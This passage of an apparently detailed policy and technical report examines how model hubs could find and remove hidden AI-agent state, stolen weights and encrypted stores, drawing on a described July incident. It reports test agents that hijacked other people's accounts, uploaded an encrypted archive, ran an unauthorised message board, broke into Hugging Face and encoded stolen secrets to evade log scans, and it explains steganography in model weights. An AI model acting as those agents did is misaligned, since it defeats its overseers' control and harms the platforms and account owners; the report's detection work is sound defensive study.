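"No match" is the hardest result to interpret. The upload may come from a model outside the 37 in the database, or someone may have trained it from scratch. It may also be a distilled model, which learned to imitate another model's answers but started with its own random weights. Structural changes can also hide a real relationship. The tool found no match for SOLAR-10.7B because SOLAR's developers had expanded an existing model from 32 layers to 48. *FNF* (2026) describes a method for recognising weights inside enlarged models, and trying it would be a sensible next test.

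The searcher should keep "no match" separate from "insufficient evidence", because modelDNA cannot read repositories that contain only PyTorch's older .bin files and cannot unpack some quantised formats. These methods also do not cover adapters, because they compare complete weight matrices. An adapter's configuration file usually names the base model. If it doesn't, the dimensions of the adapter's matrices can help narrow the possibilities.

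Running the tool on 3 million models would take about 100,000 computer-hours at two minutes each, or six weeks on 100 computers. False matches could be a bigger problem than the computing time. The tool made none in 107 comparisons of unrelated models, but even if those had been a random sample, the true rate could be as high as about 2.8%. Across 3 million models, that would be up to 84,000 false matches with just one comparison each.

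### Why a leaked private model may not match anything

A comparison needs two sets of weights. If a company trained a model from scratch and never published it, a stolen copy on Hugging Face would correctly test as unrelated to every public model family, but so would any other model trained from scratch.

A leaked model can still match a public model if its developer built it on that model's weights. Miqu-70B, which leaked from the French company Mistral, matched Llama 2 70B for this reason. A searcher who saw only that match might have mistaken the leak for an ordinary fine-tune.

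A model trained from scratch can be recognised only with its developer's help. The developer could share hashes with the hubs, but these would catch only exact copies. A modelDNA fingerprint is about 1.5 megabytes and could also identify altered copies, but it contains samples of the weights, which the developer may not want to share. The developer could instead download suspicious uploads and compare them privately with its own model.

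A model's size can help reviewers decide which unmatched uploads to send to developers. Many people can train a small model from scratch, but very few organisations can afford to train one with hundreds of billions of parameters, so a huge unmatched model from an unknown account deserves attention even if it has no other warning signs.

### Whether hubs should require provenance metadata

Hubs could improve the evidence by requiring uploaders to say where their models came from. OpenSSF notes that nothing on Hugging Face or Kaggle indicates whether an uploaded model matches what its developer intended to train. In a survey reported in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), both model publishers and users considered undocumented base models and fragmented registries the most critical barriers to tracing a model's history.

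But a signing requirement would be harder on individuals than on large companies. A company can add signing to its release system once, while someone who uploads a single model from a laptop would have to learn an unfamiliar process. When PyPI introduced attestations in 2024, a user complained in the forum discussion *PyPI now supports digital attestations* that even the manual method required GitHub's build service. PyPI has since extended trusted publishing to privately run GitLab servers, but a mandate at launch would have excluded people who did not use GitHub.

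Some contributors also have good reasons to stay anonymous. In July 2025, an anonymous group published evidence that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, the models had a correlation of 0.927 on one measure of their weights, compared with roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied the claim, and the group's repository later disappeared. Whether or not the group was right, a rule requiring legal names could discourage people from publishing evidence against a powerful company.

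A real-name rule would also do little against the agents in the July attack, because they used other people's accounts. Signing with a hub account, as OpenSSF tried with Kaggle, is a reasonable alternative because it lets people keep a pseudonym and still shows whether later files come from the same account.

The most useful requirement would be for anyone uploading new weights to answer one question about which base model they used, with "trained from scratch" and "don't know" among the possible answers. Answering would take a small contributor a few seconds and reveal nothing about their identity. An agent could lie, but the hub could compare the answer with the weights and ask a person to review clear contradictions. The hub should not penalise "don't know", because people often build on models with poor records. The requirement would not affect agents that store only prompts and memory.

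## Encrypted and unreadable files: how to recognise them and whether to flag them

Comparing weights only works if the searcher's software can read the file. An unreadable file may be encrypted, meaning scrambled so that only someone with the key can recover the contents. It may also be compressed, stored in a format the software doesn't support, or one piece of a larger file, and these three usually have nothing to do with secrecy. An agent that kept passwords or private notes in a public repository would have a good reason to encrypt them, but many ordinary users also have good reasons to encrypt their files.

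*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020), which searched 46,753 Android apps for encrypted models, warns against assuming that a model is encrypted because standard software can't open it. That assumption produces many false alarms, because some developers use their own formats or pack several models into one file.

### Checking the header and the size

Most file formats start with a recognisable header. A ZIP archive normally begins with the letters PK, and a GGUF model with the letters GGUF. A safetensors file begins with a list of its tensors (the tables of numbers that make up the weights), with the dimensions, number format and position of each. If a file's name ends in ".safetensors" but the file doesn't begin with this list, it is damaged, mislabelled, encrypted or incomplete.

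If there is a list, the searcher can check whether the tensors account for all the bytes:

expected size = header + sum over all tensors of (number of values × bits per value ÷ 8)

A 4,096 × 4,096 tensor at 16 bits per value should take up about 33.6 megabytes. If all the tensors in a 16-gigabyte file total only 15 gigabytes, the remaining gigabyte needs an explanation. Gaps of a few bytes are normal because some formats add padding. Both checks need only the file's size and its first few megabytes, so the searcher doesn't have to download the whole model.

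A file can also be much too small. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) describes a Hugging Face repository that appeared to hold a Qwen2 model, which would need about 300 megabytes of weights. Its 10.2-kilobyte weight file was malware. People downloaded the repository 108 times in three days. None of the site's scanners flagged it, although a simple size check would have shown that something was wrong.

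A compressed file usually has a header that identifies its format, so the searcher can unpack it and test the contents. Fragments are harder because normally only the first has a header, and the searcher needs all of them to rebuild the file. If the file is also encrypted, like the archive that OpenAI's agents uploaded in five parts in July, the searcher needs the key too.

### Measuring byte entropy

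Byte entropy measures how evenly a file uses the 256 possible values of a byte:

H = −Σ p(b) × log₂ p(b)

Here p(b) is the share of the file's bytes that have the value b, and the sum covers every value that occurs. If all the bytes are the same, H is 0. If only four values occur, all equally often, H is 2. If all 256 possible values occur equally often, H is 8, its maximum. Good encryption makes bytes look random, so large encrypted files have an H very close to 8.

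Sun and colleagues measured the entropy of ten encrypted model files and used the average, 7.99, as their threshold for encryption. Unencrypted models in one Chinese app store typically had entropy between 3.5 and 7.5. Compressed files also have entropy close to 8, so the researchers used file types and headers to rule them out.

The threshold should depend on the file's size. In a small file, chance makes some byte values more common than others, so even random bytes score a little below 8. The expected score for N random bytes is roughly 8 − 184 ÷ N. An encrypted note of 2,000 bytes would score about 7.91, below the 7.99 threshold, while 50 kilobytes of encrypted notes would score about 7.996.

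Entropy also ignores the order of the bytes. A file that repeatedly counted from 0 to 255 would score exactly 8, but a compression program could shrink it to almost nothing, so trying to compress the file is a useful second test.

### How much weights compress

Developers usually publish language models in BF16, which stores each number in 16 bits. One bit holds the sign, eight hold the exponent, which sets the number's rough size, and seven hold the fraction, which gives the finer detail. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (Zhang, Sui et al., 2025) found that the sign and fraction are close to random, but the exponent is not. Only about 40 of the exponent's 256 possible values ever occur, and some are far more common than others, so its eight bits carry only about 2.6 bits of information. Each 16-bit number therefore contains about 1 + 2.6 + 7 = 10.6 bits of information, or 66% of its size.

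In practice, Zhang and colleagues reduced an 8-billion-parameter model from 16.06 to 11.23 gigabytes, or 70% of its original size, without losing any information. In *ZipNN*, Hershcovitch, Wood and colleagues (2024) came even closer to the calculated limit. The table gives their results, except the last row, which shows what good encryption should produce.

| Contents of the file | Size after compression |
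|---|---|
| 16-bit weights in BF16 | 66–67% |
| 16-bit weights in FP16, an alternative format | 67–85% |
| 32-bit weights | About 83%, or 34–48% where the numbers had been rounded |
| Weights quantised with GPTQ or AWQ, two common methods | 85–91% |
| Some quantised GGUF models | 100% |
| Encrypted data | About 100% |

A searcher who tests for encryption by compressing files could mistake an ordinary model for an encrypted one if they use LZ4 or Snappy. These programs look for repeated sequences of bytes, and they did not shrink Llama 3.1 at all. Zstd, a widely used general program, reduced it to 77.7% of its original size. Hershcovitch and colleagues reduced it to 66.4% with their own program, which compresses the exponents separately.

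Quantised models are likely to be the main source of false alarms, because they are extremely common on Hugging Face and can look almost as random as encrypted data. Quantisation removes much of the unused space that makes 16-bit weights compressible. Losslessly compressed weights also fail the test.

Checking the header can settle most of these cases. An ordinary GGUF model has a readable list of tensors that matches the file's size, while a fully encrypted file does not. A file is more suspicious if its header lists BF16 weights but its contents don't compress, even with a program designed for weights. All five BF16 models in the *ZipNN* table shrank by about a third, so such a file probably doesn't contain ordinary trained weights.

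### Detecting data hidden in a working model

A file can pass all of these tests and still contain something besides a model. Steganography is the practice of hiding data inside other data, in this case by slightly changing a model's weights so that the model still works. Researchers measure the amount of hidden data with the embedding rate:

embedding rate = hidden bits ÷ (number of weights × bits per weight)

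Gilkarov and Dubin (2023) describe *Steganalysis of AI Models LSB Attacks* as the first work on detecting data hidden in model weights. They took four collections of small image-recognition models, made altered copies with data hidden in every weight, and trained classifiers to tell the altered models from the clean ones. They had little success with a single detector for all kinds of model, so they trained a separate one for each model architecture.

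A year later, Gilkarov and Dubin (2024), in *Model X-Ray*, tried a method that needs much less training data:

1. Split each 32-bit weight into its four bytes.
2. Make a greyscale picture from all the first bytes, another from all the second bytes, and so on, then place the four pictures side by side.
3. Train a neural network to group pictures of clean models together and pictures of altered models together.
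4. Give a new model the label of the group it is closer to.

This detector was trained on only six examples: three clean models and an altered copy of each. The table compares the results of the two studies. Random guessing would be right about half the time.

| Study | Models in the test | Embedding rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, one of three methods | Same small architecture as in training | 72% | 85–99% |
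| 2023, same method | Same small architecture as in training | 63% | 49–55% |
| 2024 | New architectures, up to 10 million parameters | 19% or more | About 100% |
| 2024 | New architectures, up to 10 million parameters | 3% | 55–65% |
| 2024 | New architectures, 10–100 million parameters | 19% or more | At least 70% |
| 2024 | New architectures, 10–100 million parameters | 50% or more | 100% |

The 2024 detector is a clear improvement, but its perfect scores on models of up to 10 million parameters come from only five new architectures. Accuracy also fell on larger models, and the largest tested had about 100 million parameters, far fewer than a typical language model. All the models in both studies were image recognition models that stored their weights as 32-bit numbers, whereas most language models use 16 bits or fewer.

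Gilkarov and Dubin also tested the detector on a hiding method it had not seen in training. The best run was 80% accurate, but the researchers picked it from many runs, and the test set had only 3 clean models and 13 altered ones. Labelling every model as altered would have been 81% accurate.

False alarms make such a detector hard to use on a whole hub. The best overall score reported on the smaller models shows only that the detector labels at least 70% of clean models correctly. If it did no better than 70% on Hugging Face, it would wrongly flag almost 900,000 of the hub's 2.96 million models.

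These detectors are also poorly suited to finding agent state. An agent's notes might take up 50 kilobytes, a tiny fraction of a language model's size, and neither study tested an embedding rate nearly that low. A clean result would therefore be very weak evidence that a model contains no hidden notes.

Comparing SHA-256 hashes is much more reliable for a model that is supposed to be an exact copy of a published one. This doesn't work for fine-tuned models, whose weights are meant to differ from the original. Hidden data is useless without a program to extract it, so the searcher should also look for unexplained code in the same repository or in others from the same account.

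### Ordinary reasons to publish an unreadable file

People upload unreadable files for many legitimate reasons:

- Benchmark authors encrypt test questions and answers so that AI companies don't accidentally train on them.
- Companies encrypt private models that they distribute through a public site to paying customers.
- Owners of licensed text, images or recordings may allow a researcher to share them only with people who have signed an agreement.
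- Dataset creators compress files to save space and download time, or split them into pieces.

Private repositories meet only some of these needs. Hugging Face promises reasonable measures to keep them confidential but may access or share private information under its privacy policy, according to the terms quoted in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Terms of Service* (2026). The July attack is a stronger reason to encrypt, because the agents could not have read the private test archive they copied if its owner had encrypted it and kept the key elsewhere.

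No one seems to have published a count of encrypted or otherwise unreadable files on any model hub. The closest figure is for phone apps. Sun and colleagues identified 1,468 apps with machine-learning models, and 41% of them left their models entirely unprotected, so encryption was common in the rest. That share can't be applied to a hub, because the app developers were trying to keep customers from copying their models, while most people who upload a model to a hub want others to use it.

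The same study found that 347 apps shared 18 protected models. A searcher can detect this kind of repetition without decryption keys, because exact copies of an encrypted file have the same hash. An unreadable file that appears under several unrelated accounts is worth investigating.

### What the platforms' rules cover

Hugging Face's storage rules require anyone uploading a large dataset to describe it, share it so that others can reuse it, and use formats that work well with the site. The rules don't mention encryption, but a large encrypted dataset with no explanation would probably fail all three conditions. Uploaders who can't meet the conditions because of the kind of data they have can contact the company, so there may be legitimate exceptions.

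Hugging Face's content rules are broader. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* (2026) quotes a ban on "hosting excessive or irrelevant data in repositories", which could cover gigabytes of unexplained encrypted files. Hugging Face can remove content and suspend accounts, and the policy also lets it moderate other types of content as machine learning develops. It could therefore act against an encrypted store without a new rule, but uploaders can't tell from this wording what is acceptable.

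GitHub prohibits "automated excessive bulk activity", and its examples include spam and cryptocurrency mining. A single encrypted file would not break that rule. npm's ban on using the registry as a general-purpose database is more relevant, but it also applies to readable files.

### Whether to flag unreadable files

| Policy | Main benefit | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Allow without a label | No burden on uploaders | Every searcher has to repeat the tests |
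| Label automatically | Searchers can find and count the files | Poor tests would mislabel quantised models |
| Require a stated purpose | Staff can compare the answer with the account | The answer may be false |
| Limit the size | Storing large private weights becomes harder | Encrypted notes would still fit |
| Forbid | The rule is simple | It would block legitimate uses and be hard to enforce |

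Only the key holder can check an encrypted file for stolen weights or an agent's memory, which is the safety argument for banning such files. But a ban would take a useful protection away from people with private data and make it harder for researchers to keep benchmark answers out of training data. It would also do little to stop a small agent, which could keep its notes as ordinary text or store them on another service.

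A size limit is better targeted, because large private weights are hard to store for free elsewhere. The limit would have to apply to an account's total size, since an uploader could split a large file into smaller ones. Companies that distribute large encrypted models would need exceptions.

Automatic labels are a good first step. The hub could check each new file's header, size and entropy, and mark it "contents not readable" if it matches neither a known format nor ordinary text. The label should not call the file unsafe. The labels would give searchers a list to work from and the hub its first count of such files.

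For public files with that label, the hub could also ask the uploader to choose a purpose, such as "benchmark answers" or "licensed data", and give a contact. If it asked only above a set size, such as the "first few gigabytes" in Hugging Face's storage rules, most people would never see the question. An agent could invent an answer, but reviewers could check it with the organisation the agent named. A benchmark that no researcher has heard of would be worth investigating.

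## Combining weak signals, and judging whether a hub is clear

A label such as "contents not readable" would give searchers a list of files to check, but most of those files would not contain agent state. Every other sign of agent state has the same problem, because real cases are presumably rare.

### Why one accurate scan is not enough

Suppose 10 of a hub's 3 million repositories contain agent state, and a scan catches 90% of them (its sensitivity) but wrongly flags 0.1% of the other repositories (its false-alarm rate). Hugging Face has about 3 million models, but the other numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured them.

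| Repositories | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With agent state | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Ordinary | About 3,000 | About 2,997,000 | 2,999,990 |

Only 9 of about 3,009 flagged repositories are real finds, so the chance that any one of them contains agent state is 0.3%. The general formula is a form of Bayes' theorem:

chance that a flag is correct = (b × s) ÷ (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate (the share of all repositories that contain agent state), s is the sensitivity, and f is the false-alarm rate. Perfect sensitivity would add just one real find. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would help much more, raising the chance that a flagged repository contains agent state to about 3%.

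Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same calculation for a small computer network that produced a million log records a day, 20 of them from break-ins. Even if a detector caught every break-in, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would mean that only about 2% of its alarms were correct. Axelsson expected the person on duty to start ignoring them. Research on industrial plant control suggested that most operators have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argued that it was still unclear how low a false-alarm rate has to be.

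A clean result for a single repository adds almost no information, because nearly every repository is already ordinary. In this example, the chance that a randomly chosen repository is ordinary rises from 99.9997% to 99.99997%. But the searcher wants to know about all 3 million, and the chance that the scan catches all 10 real cases is only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%.

### Combining signals

Further checks can narrow down the flagged repositories, and likelihood ratios measure how much each check helps. A signal's likelihood ratio is the share of real cases that have it divided by the share of ordinary repositories that have it. For the scan above, the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.001 = 900.

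odds after a check = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The odds before the scan were about 1 to 300,000. Multiplying by 900 gives about 1 to 333, which is the same 0.3%.

Now suppose the searcher checks every flagged repository for two more signals. One is a complete folder, with an agent's memory, schedule and keys stored together. The other is an account with no traceable owner. These percentages are also illustrative:

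| Signal | Share of real cases | Share of false alarms | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete folder | 60% | 2% | 30 |
| No traceable owner | 80% | 20% | 4 |

If a repository has both signals, its odds rise by a factor of 30 × 4 = 120, to about 120 to 333, or a 26% chance. A missing signal lowers the odds. Lacking a complete folder, for example, multiplies them by 0.40 ÷ 0.98 = 0.41.

| Signals present | Real cases | False alarms | Chance of agent state |
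|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 4.3 | 12 | 26% |
| Complete folder only | 1.1 | 48 | 2.2% |
| No traceable owner only | 2.9 | 588 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 0.7 | 2,352 | 0.03% |

Someone who read the 65 repositories with a complete folder could expect to find about 5 of the 10 real cases. At ten minutes each, that would take 11 hours, compared with 500 hours for everything the scan flagged. Adding the repositories that only lack an owner would raise the expected total to about 8, but the work would take about 110 hours. Ranking the results makes the search practical, but a searcher who stops after 65 repositories will probably miss almost half of the real cases.

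### Signals that measure the same thing

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the signals are independent within each group. Among the real cases, a complete folder must not change the chance that the owner is missing, and the same must hold among the false alarms. This condition often fails on a hub where, for example, neglected repositories tend to lack downloads, descriptions and updates together.

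Suppose the searcher replaces the ownership check with another program that looks for complete folders. On its own, this program also has a ratio of 30.

| How the two programs are related | Combined ratio | Chance of agent state if both flag a repository |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 900 | 73% |
| Partly overlapping | 48 | 13% |
| Always in agreement | 30 | 8% |

The middle row covers the case where the new program flags 80% of the real cases and 50% of the false alarms that the original program flags. The new program therefore contributes a factor of 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6, not 30. If the two programs always agree, the new one contributes nothing, and a searcher who multiplied the ratios anyway would report a 73% chance when the correct figure was 8%.

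A searcher can avoid this mistake by measuring each new signal among repositories that already have the earlier ones. False alarms are plentiful, so the searcher can label a few hundred by hand and count how often the signals occur together. Real cases are rare, so the percentages for them will be guesses until somebody tests the search on realistic examples.

### An order of work

The cheapest checks should come first, because they apply to every repository. The costs below are rough and draw on figures from earlier sections.

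| Step | What the searcher examines | What it can settle | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. File lists and hashes | Names, sizes and SHA-256 hashes | Which weights are exact copies of published ones, and which repositories have standard agent files | Up to a few million small requests |
| 2. Metadata | Model tags, file headers, commit times and account details | Whether the files fit their description | More requests, and a few megabytes for some files |
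| 3. Content | Notes, prompts and scripts, then any unmatched weights | Whether the notes belong to an agent in use, and whether the weights come from a published family | About a cent for a language model to read 50 kilobytes, and two minutes of computing to compare an 8-billion-parameter model |
| 4. Human review | The repository, its owner's answers and the platform's private logs | Who authorised the upload | At least ten minutes of staff time |

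An early step should exclude only what it can rule out. A matching hash, for example, clears the weights but not the text files beside them. Losses also add up across steps. If each of the four steps keeps 90% of the real cases that reach it, and the losses are independent, only about 66% survive all four. The searcher can check for these losses by sending a few randomly chosen rejects on to the next step.

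Private logs come last because only the platform can read them and the work is slow. Searching them can also miss evidence that is encoded. In noze's account of the July investigation, a simple scan of Hugging Face's logs found only a quarter of the secrets the agents had taken. Investigators found the rest after working out how the agents encoded their messages.

Waiting for more evidence is a poor substitute for these steps, because a dormant agent's repository may never produce another signal. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise between acting on every alarm, which is costly, and ignoring alarms, which makes the detector useless. That compromise makes sense when a person is still using the computer system.

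### Sorting the results with a language model

A language model could read thousands of flagged repositories cheaply. The 2026 evidence on how well models do this kind of work comes from corporate security alerts, so it is only a rough guide to how well they would do it on a hub.

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports the most encouraging results. GPT-5 judged 98% of alerts correctly in one collection and 97% in another, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet judged 96% and 89% correctly. GPT-5 also cleared all 80 harmless alerts. But a model that wrongly flags 3.7% of harmless alerts would still clear all 80 about one time in twenty, and it would leave about 110 of the example's 3,000 false alarms uncleared. One of the collections had only five real attacks, and each model missed one.

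These tests also gave the models much of the evidence they needed. According to *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), each task pairs an alert with a selected recording of network traffic. The paper introduces ALERT-BENCH, a more realistic benchmark in which the model must search a live log system before it closes or escalates an alert. The paper also says that existing automation has not reliably avoided both missed attacks and unnecessary escalations.

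*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested a model that reviewed alerts from a detector that had caught 39 of 73 attacks. The model closed about 90% of the false alarms, but also 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts in which part of an attack was visible to it. This removed 12 to 17 of the 39 detected attacks entirely from the analysts' queue.

These figures imply a likelihood ratio of about 5 to 8 for an alert the model kept open. If the same ratio applied to the 3,009 flagged repositories, the model would keep 250 to 300 false alarms and only 4 to 6 of the 9 real finds. This would save much of the reading, but the model is too unreliable to dismiss repositories on its own. It would be better to have the model rank them and a person read the top of the list and a random sample from the bottom.

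A model may also refuse to read the files. When Hugging Face began analysing the July attack, commercial models blocked its requests because their safety systems could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an openly published model, on its own computers. A hub should test its model on suspicious files before an incident, and record any repository the model refuses to read as unread, not clean.

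### Alerts that people saw but did not escalate

A correct flag is useful only if someone acts on it. OpenAI's responders found the agents' message board two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, but the test continued. OpenAI also resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, two days after it found that agents had taken over the registry. More sensitive detectors would not have helped, because people already had the evidence and underestimated it.

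Hugging Face had a similar problem. noze, summarising Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), reports that several security systems produced signals during the attack, but the signals stayed at too low a priority and nobody connected them in time. Connecting alerts did eventually expose the break-in, so the problem was probably delay. The intruders had spread through the company's systems over a weekend. Hugging Face says that severe alerts now reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

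OpenAI now pages staff at any hour for its most severe alerts, and expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also deciding which discoveries staff must escalate, including unauthorised communication between agents. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is weak evidence about future incidents, because the company improved its monitoring after studying this one.

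A hub could not safely adopt the 30-minute rule for every flagged repository. In the example, this would suspend about 3,000 innocent projects until someone proved them harmless. The rule would be more reasonable for the 16 or so repositories with both extra signals, although about 12 of those would still be innocent. Reviewers can usually take days over a dormant repository if a named person must decide by a set date. They should move faster if the logs show that someone has started downloading the files.

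### What a random sample can establish

Instead of scanning the whole hub, a searcher could choose repositories at random and have people read them closely. If n repositories contain no agent state, the 95% upper bound on the base rate, p, comes from this equation:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p is roughly 3 ÷ n

If a search of 3,000 sampled repositories finds no agent state, the upper bound on the share of repositories that contain it is about 0.1%. If the true share were higher, more than 95% of samples this size would include at least one real case. A hub with 3 million repositories could still contain about 3,000 with agent state.

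| Repositories read, with no finds | Real cases that could remain among 3 million |
|---|---|
| 3,000 | About 3,000 |
| 30,000 | About 300 |
| 300,000 | About 28 |
| 777,000 | About 10 |
| 2.85 million | None |

Ruling out something rare by sampling therefore means reading a very large number of repositories. The table's figures also hold only if the readers recognise every real case. If they recognise only half, a hub where 3,000 sampled repositories looked clean could still have up to about 6,000 cases. The sample must come from a complete list of the hub, not just its popular models. It cannot cover private repositories unless the platform takes part.

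A small sample is much better at measuring something common, such as how many repositories a text check would flag. If the check flagged 30 of 3,000 sampled repositories, the true share would probably be between 0.7% and 1.4%, or 20,000 to 43,000 repositories across the hub. That range is narrow enough to budget for reviewing them.

### Testing the search with planted repositories

To measure sensitivity, a hub can plant harmless examples and count how many its own search finds:

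1. One team creates test repositories with invented notes, disabled keys and small files of random weights. It varies the layout, language and age of the accounts.
2. The team records them in a private register, so that staff can remove them afterwards and do not mistake them for a real incident.
3. A separate team runs the normal search, including the human review, without knowing what to look for or how many examples there are.
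4. The teams compare the results and work out which step lost each missed example.

If the search found 27 of 30 examples, its measured sensitivity would be 90%, but its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 98%. Even finding all 30 would only support a claim that sensitivity is at least 90% for examples of this kind.

The test also depends on who plants the examples. If they have the same idea of a stored agent as the people who wrote the search, the test will show that the program works but not that the idea is right. Detectors of network attacks have long had this problem. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) cites research by Sommer and Paxson, who found that models trained on benchmark data rarely handle the variety of real traffic.

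Documented cases can make the test examples more realistic. The two repositories that HiddenLayer recovered contained tools, status messages and stolen data, so a search for agent memory and dated logs might have missed them. A test should include cleaned copies of such material as well as ordinary agent backups. It would still not cover an agent that stored its state in an unforeseen way, and planted accounts would lack the history of a stolen account.

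Once the hub's operators know how sensitive their search is, an empty search of every public repository is much stronger evidence that the hub is clear than an empty sample. If the search catches a share s of real cases and the hub contains K of them, the chance that it misses them all is (1 − s)ᴷ. The table gives the largest K for which this chance is at least 5%.

| Sensitivity of the whole search | Real cases that could remain |
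|---|---|
| 90% | 1 |
| 73% | 2 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 0% | No limit |

This calculation assumes that misses are independent, but the search is likely to miss similar repositories for the same reason. The last row applies to any kind of agent state that the search cannot recognise, however well it does on the planted examples. The random sample is the better check for those kinds, because a person may notice something the search was not programmed to find.

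A claim that a hub is clear should therefore give the date, the kinds of repository covered and two separate upper limits. In this example, an empty search with 90% sensitivity and a clean sample of 3,000 repositories would support "at most 1 public repository like our test examples, and at most about 3,000 of any other kind that the people reading the sample would have recognised".

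## Removing agent state: rules, decisions and timing

When a search finds agent state, the platform has to decide whether to remove it, under which rule and how quickly. Platforms wrote their removal procedures mainly for malware, illegal content and copyright disputes, and a dormant agent's notes may not fit any of these categories.

### From report to decision

On Hugging Face, a user can report a repository from the menu on its page by choosing a reason and writing a description. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, this opens a public discussion, so the uploader or an agent that controls the account can read the report. Anyone who suspects that a repository stores agent state should save the files before reporting it, and preferably contact Hugging Face's security team privately, as HiddenLayer did with the fake OpenAI repository.

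Hugging Face's staff then decide what to do. ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority* quotes options from asking the uploader for changes to closing the account. It notes that the policy sets no notice period before a suspension and no deadline for answering complaints.

PyPI has a button for reporting a project as malware, and its administrators handle the reports. Only one person works on safety full-time and volunteers do the rest of the work, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *PyPI exabyte year one person safety team*.

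| Platform | How to report | What staff can do | How the uploader can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | The repository's menu, or email for copyright claims | Ask for changes, lower the repository's ranking, disable access, close the account | Email the legal team |
| GitHub | An abuse report or a copyright notice | Require a login, disable or delete content, suspend the account | An online form, for up to six months |
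| PyPI | The malware button | Quarantine or delete the project, close the account | No appeal |
| npm | A support ticket for urgent security issues | Delete content without notice, suspend the account | No internal appeal in its open-source terms |

GitHub has the most detailed appeals procedure. An uploader who accepts the decision and fixes the problem can ask for reinstatement, while one who disputes the decision can appeal. A person decides every appeal. If that person also made the original decision and still thinks it was right, a colleague reviews the case independently.

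PyPI copied much of its policy from GitHub, but it describes its enforcement actions as permanent, with "no basis to reverse" them, so the quarantine stage is the best time to catch a mistake.

### Which rule would cover a dormant agent

Several existing rules come close to covering a repository that contains an agent's prompts, memory and schedule but no malware, stolen property or illegal content.

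| Rule | Platform | Would it cover the repository? |
|---|---|---|
| A person must create the account | GitHub, PyPI | Only if the agent registered the account itself |
| The account holder must be a person or a registered organisation | Hugging Face | Only if no person or organisation holds the account |
| No "excessive or irrelevant data" | Hugging Face | Possibly for large unexplained files, but doubtful for 50 kilobytes of notes |
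| No attack infrastructure | GitHub, PyPI | Only if someone uses it in an attack |
| No obfuscation that hides what software does | PyPI | Not if the files are readable |
| No use of the registry as a general-purpose database | npm | Probably, if the package is only a store for notes |

ConductAtlas (2026) quotes GitHub's rule that "You must be a human to create an Account", which is followed by a ban on registration by bots. The rule is clear but hard to enforce, because staff would have to prove who filled in the form. It also doesn't apply when a person opens an account and later lets an agent use it. npm requires users to be at least 13 but doesn't explicitly require them to be human.

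npm's content rules fit the case best. They forbid uploading a text document as if it were a package, and every package must work with npm's installation program. But agent notes inside a working package would be harder to classify, since many legitimate packages include prompts and instructions.

None of GitHub's listed violations clearly fits a small folder of notes in an account that a person opened. The same is true of PyPI's if the files are readable and harmless. Hugging Face staff could probably rely on a broader power in the company's *Terms of Service* (2022), which lets the company remove content at its sole discretion if it has "a concern" about it. PyPI can suspend an account without giving any cause. With powers this broad, two reviewers could reach opposite decisions about the same folder.

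The rules differ more when the scaffold contains hacking tools. GitHub allows material for security research and assumes that the people who post it mean well. PyPI does not, because people use PyPI to install software rather than to study it. Since July 2026, npm (2026) has required publishers of such packages to declare them and to include a file explaining their legitimate use. An undeclared package could therefore break npm's rules even if its tools were legal.

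A rule about responsibility would fit dormant agents better than a rule about file contents. PyPI (2025) defines a machine account as one that a person sets up for automated tasks, providing a valid email address and accepting responsibility for what the account does. PyPI allows only some older machine accounts, but other platforms could apply the same test to stored agents and disable access to the files if nobody accepted responsibility within a set period.

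The main objection is that many innocent owners no longer read their old email. The platform should therefore start with a reversible restriction and delete nothing until the owner has had plenty of time to reply. The test would require only a reachable contact, so contributors could keep their pseudonyms.

### Duties under EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to let people report content they consider illegal. It does not require these services to search everything they host or to remove an agent's notes if the notes are legal.

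The Act still affects how a platform removes legal files under the platform's own rules. The platform must give the uploader its reasons, and online platforms above a certain size must offer an internal complaint procedure. EU users can also take a dispute to a certified outside body. If an agent controls the account, the agent may receive the platform's reasons, so staff should finish collecting evidence before sending them.

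An outside body can review a decision only if it can see the content. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers disputes with social media companies, found that platforms were unable or unwilling to supply the content in the vast majority of cases about suspended accounts. The centre also disagreed with about 65% of the removals it reviewed under rules on restricted goods and services. People mostly dispute decisions they think are wrong, so this figure is not the error rate for all removals, but it is a good reason for a hub to keep a copy of anything it takes down.

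The EU's AI Act mainly puts duties on the companies that develop or use AI systems. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must protect them against theft and report serious incidents. These duties would apply to the developer of a stolen model that turned up on a hub, but they are much less useful for a folder of notes with no known owner.

Regulators have begun to look at hubs because of illegal content. *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that the European Commission was examining claims that Hugging Face gave access to tools for making such material. The Commission pointed to both Acts, but its inquiry does not concern dormant agents.

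### Published figures on removals

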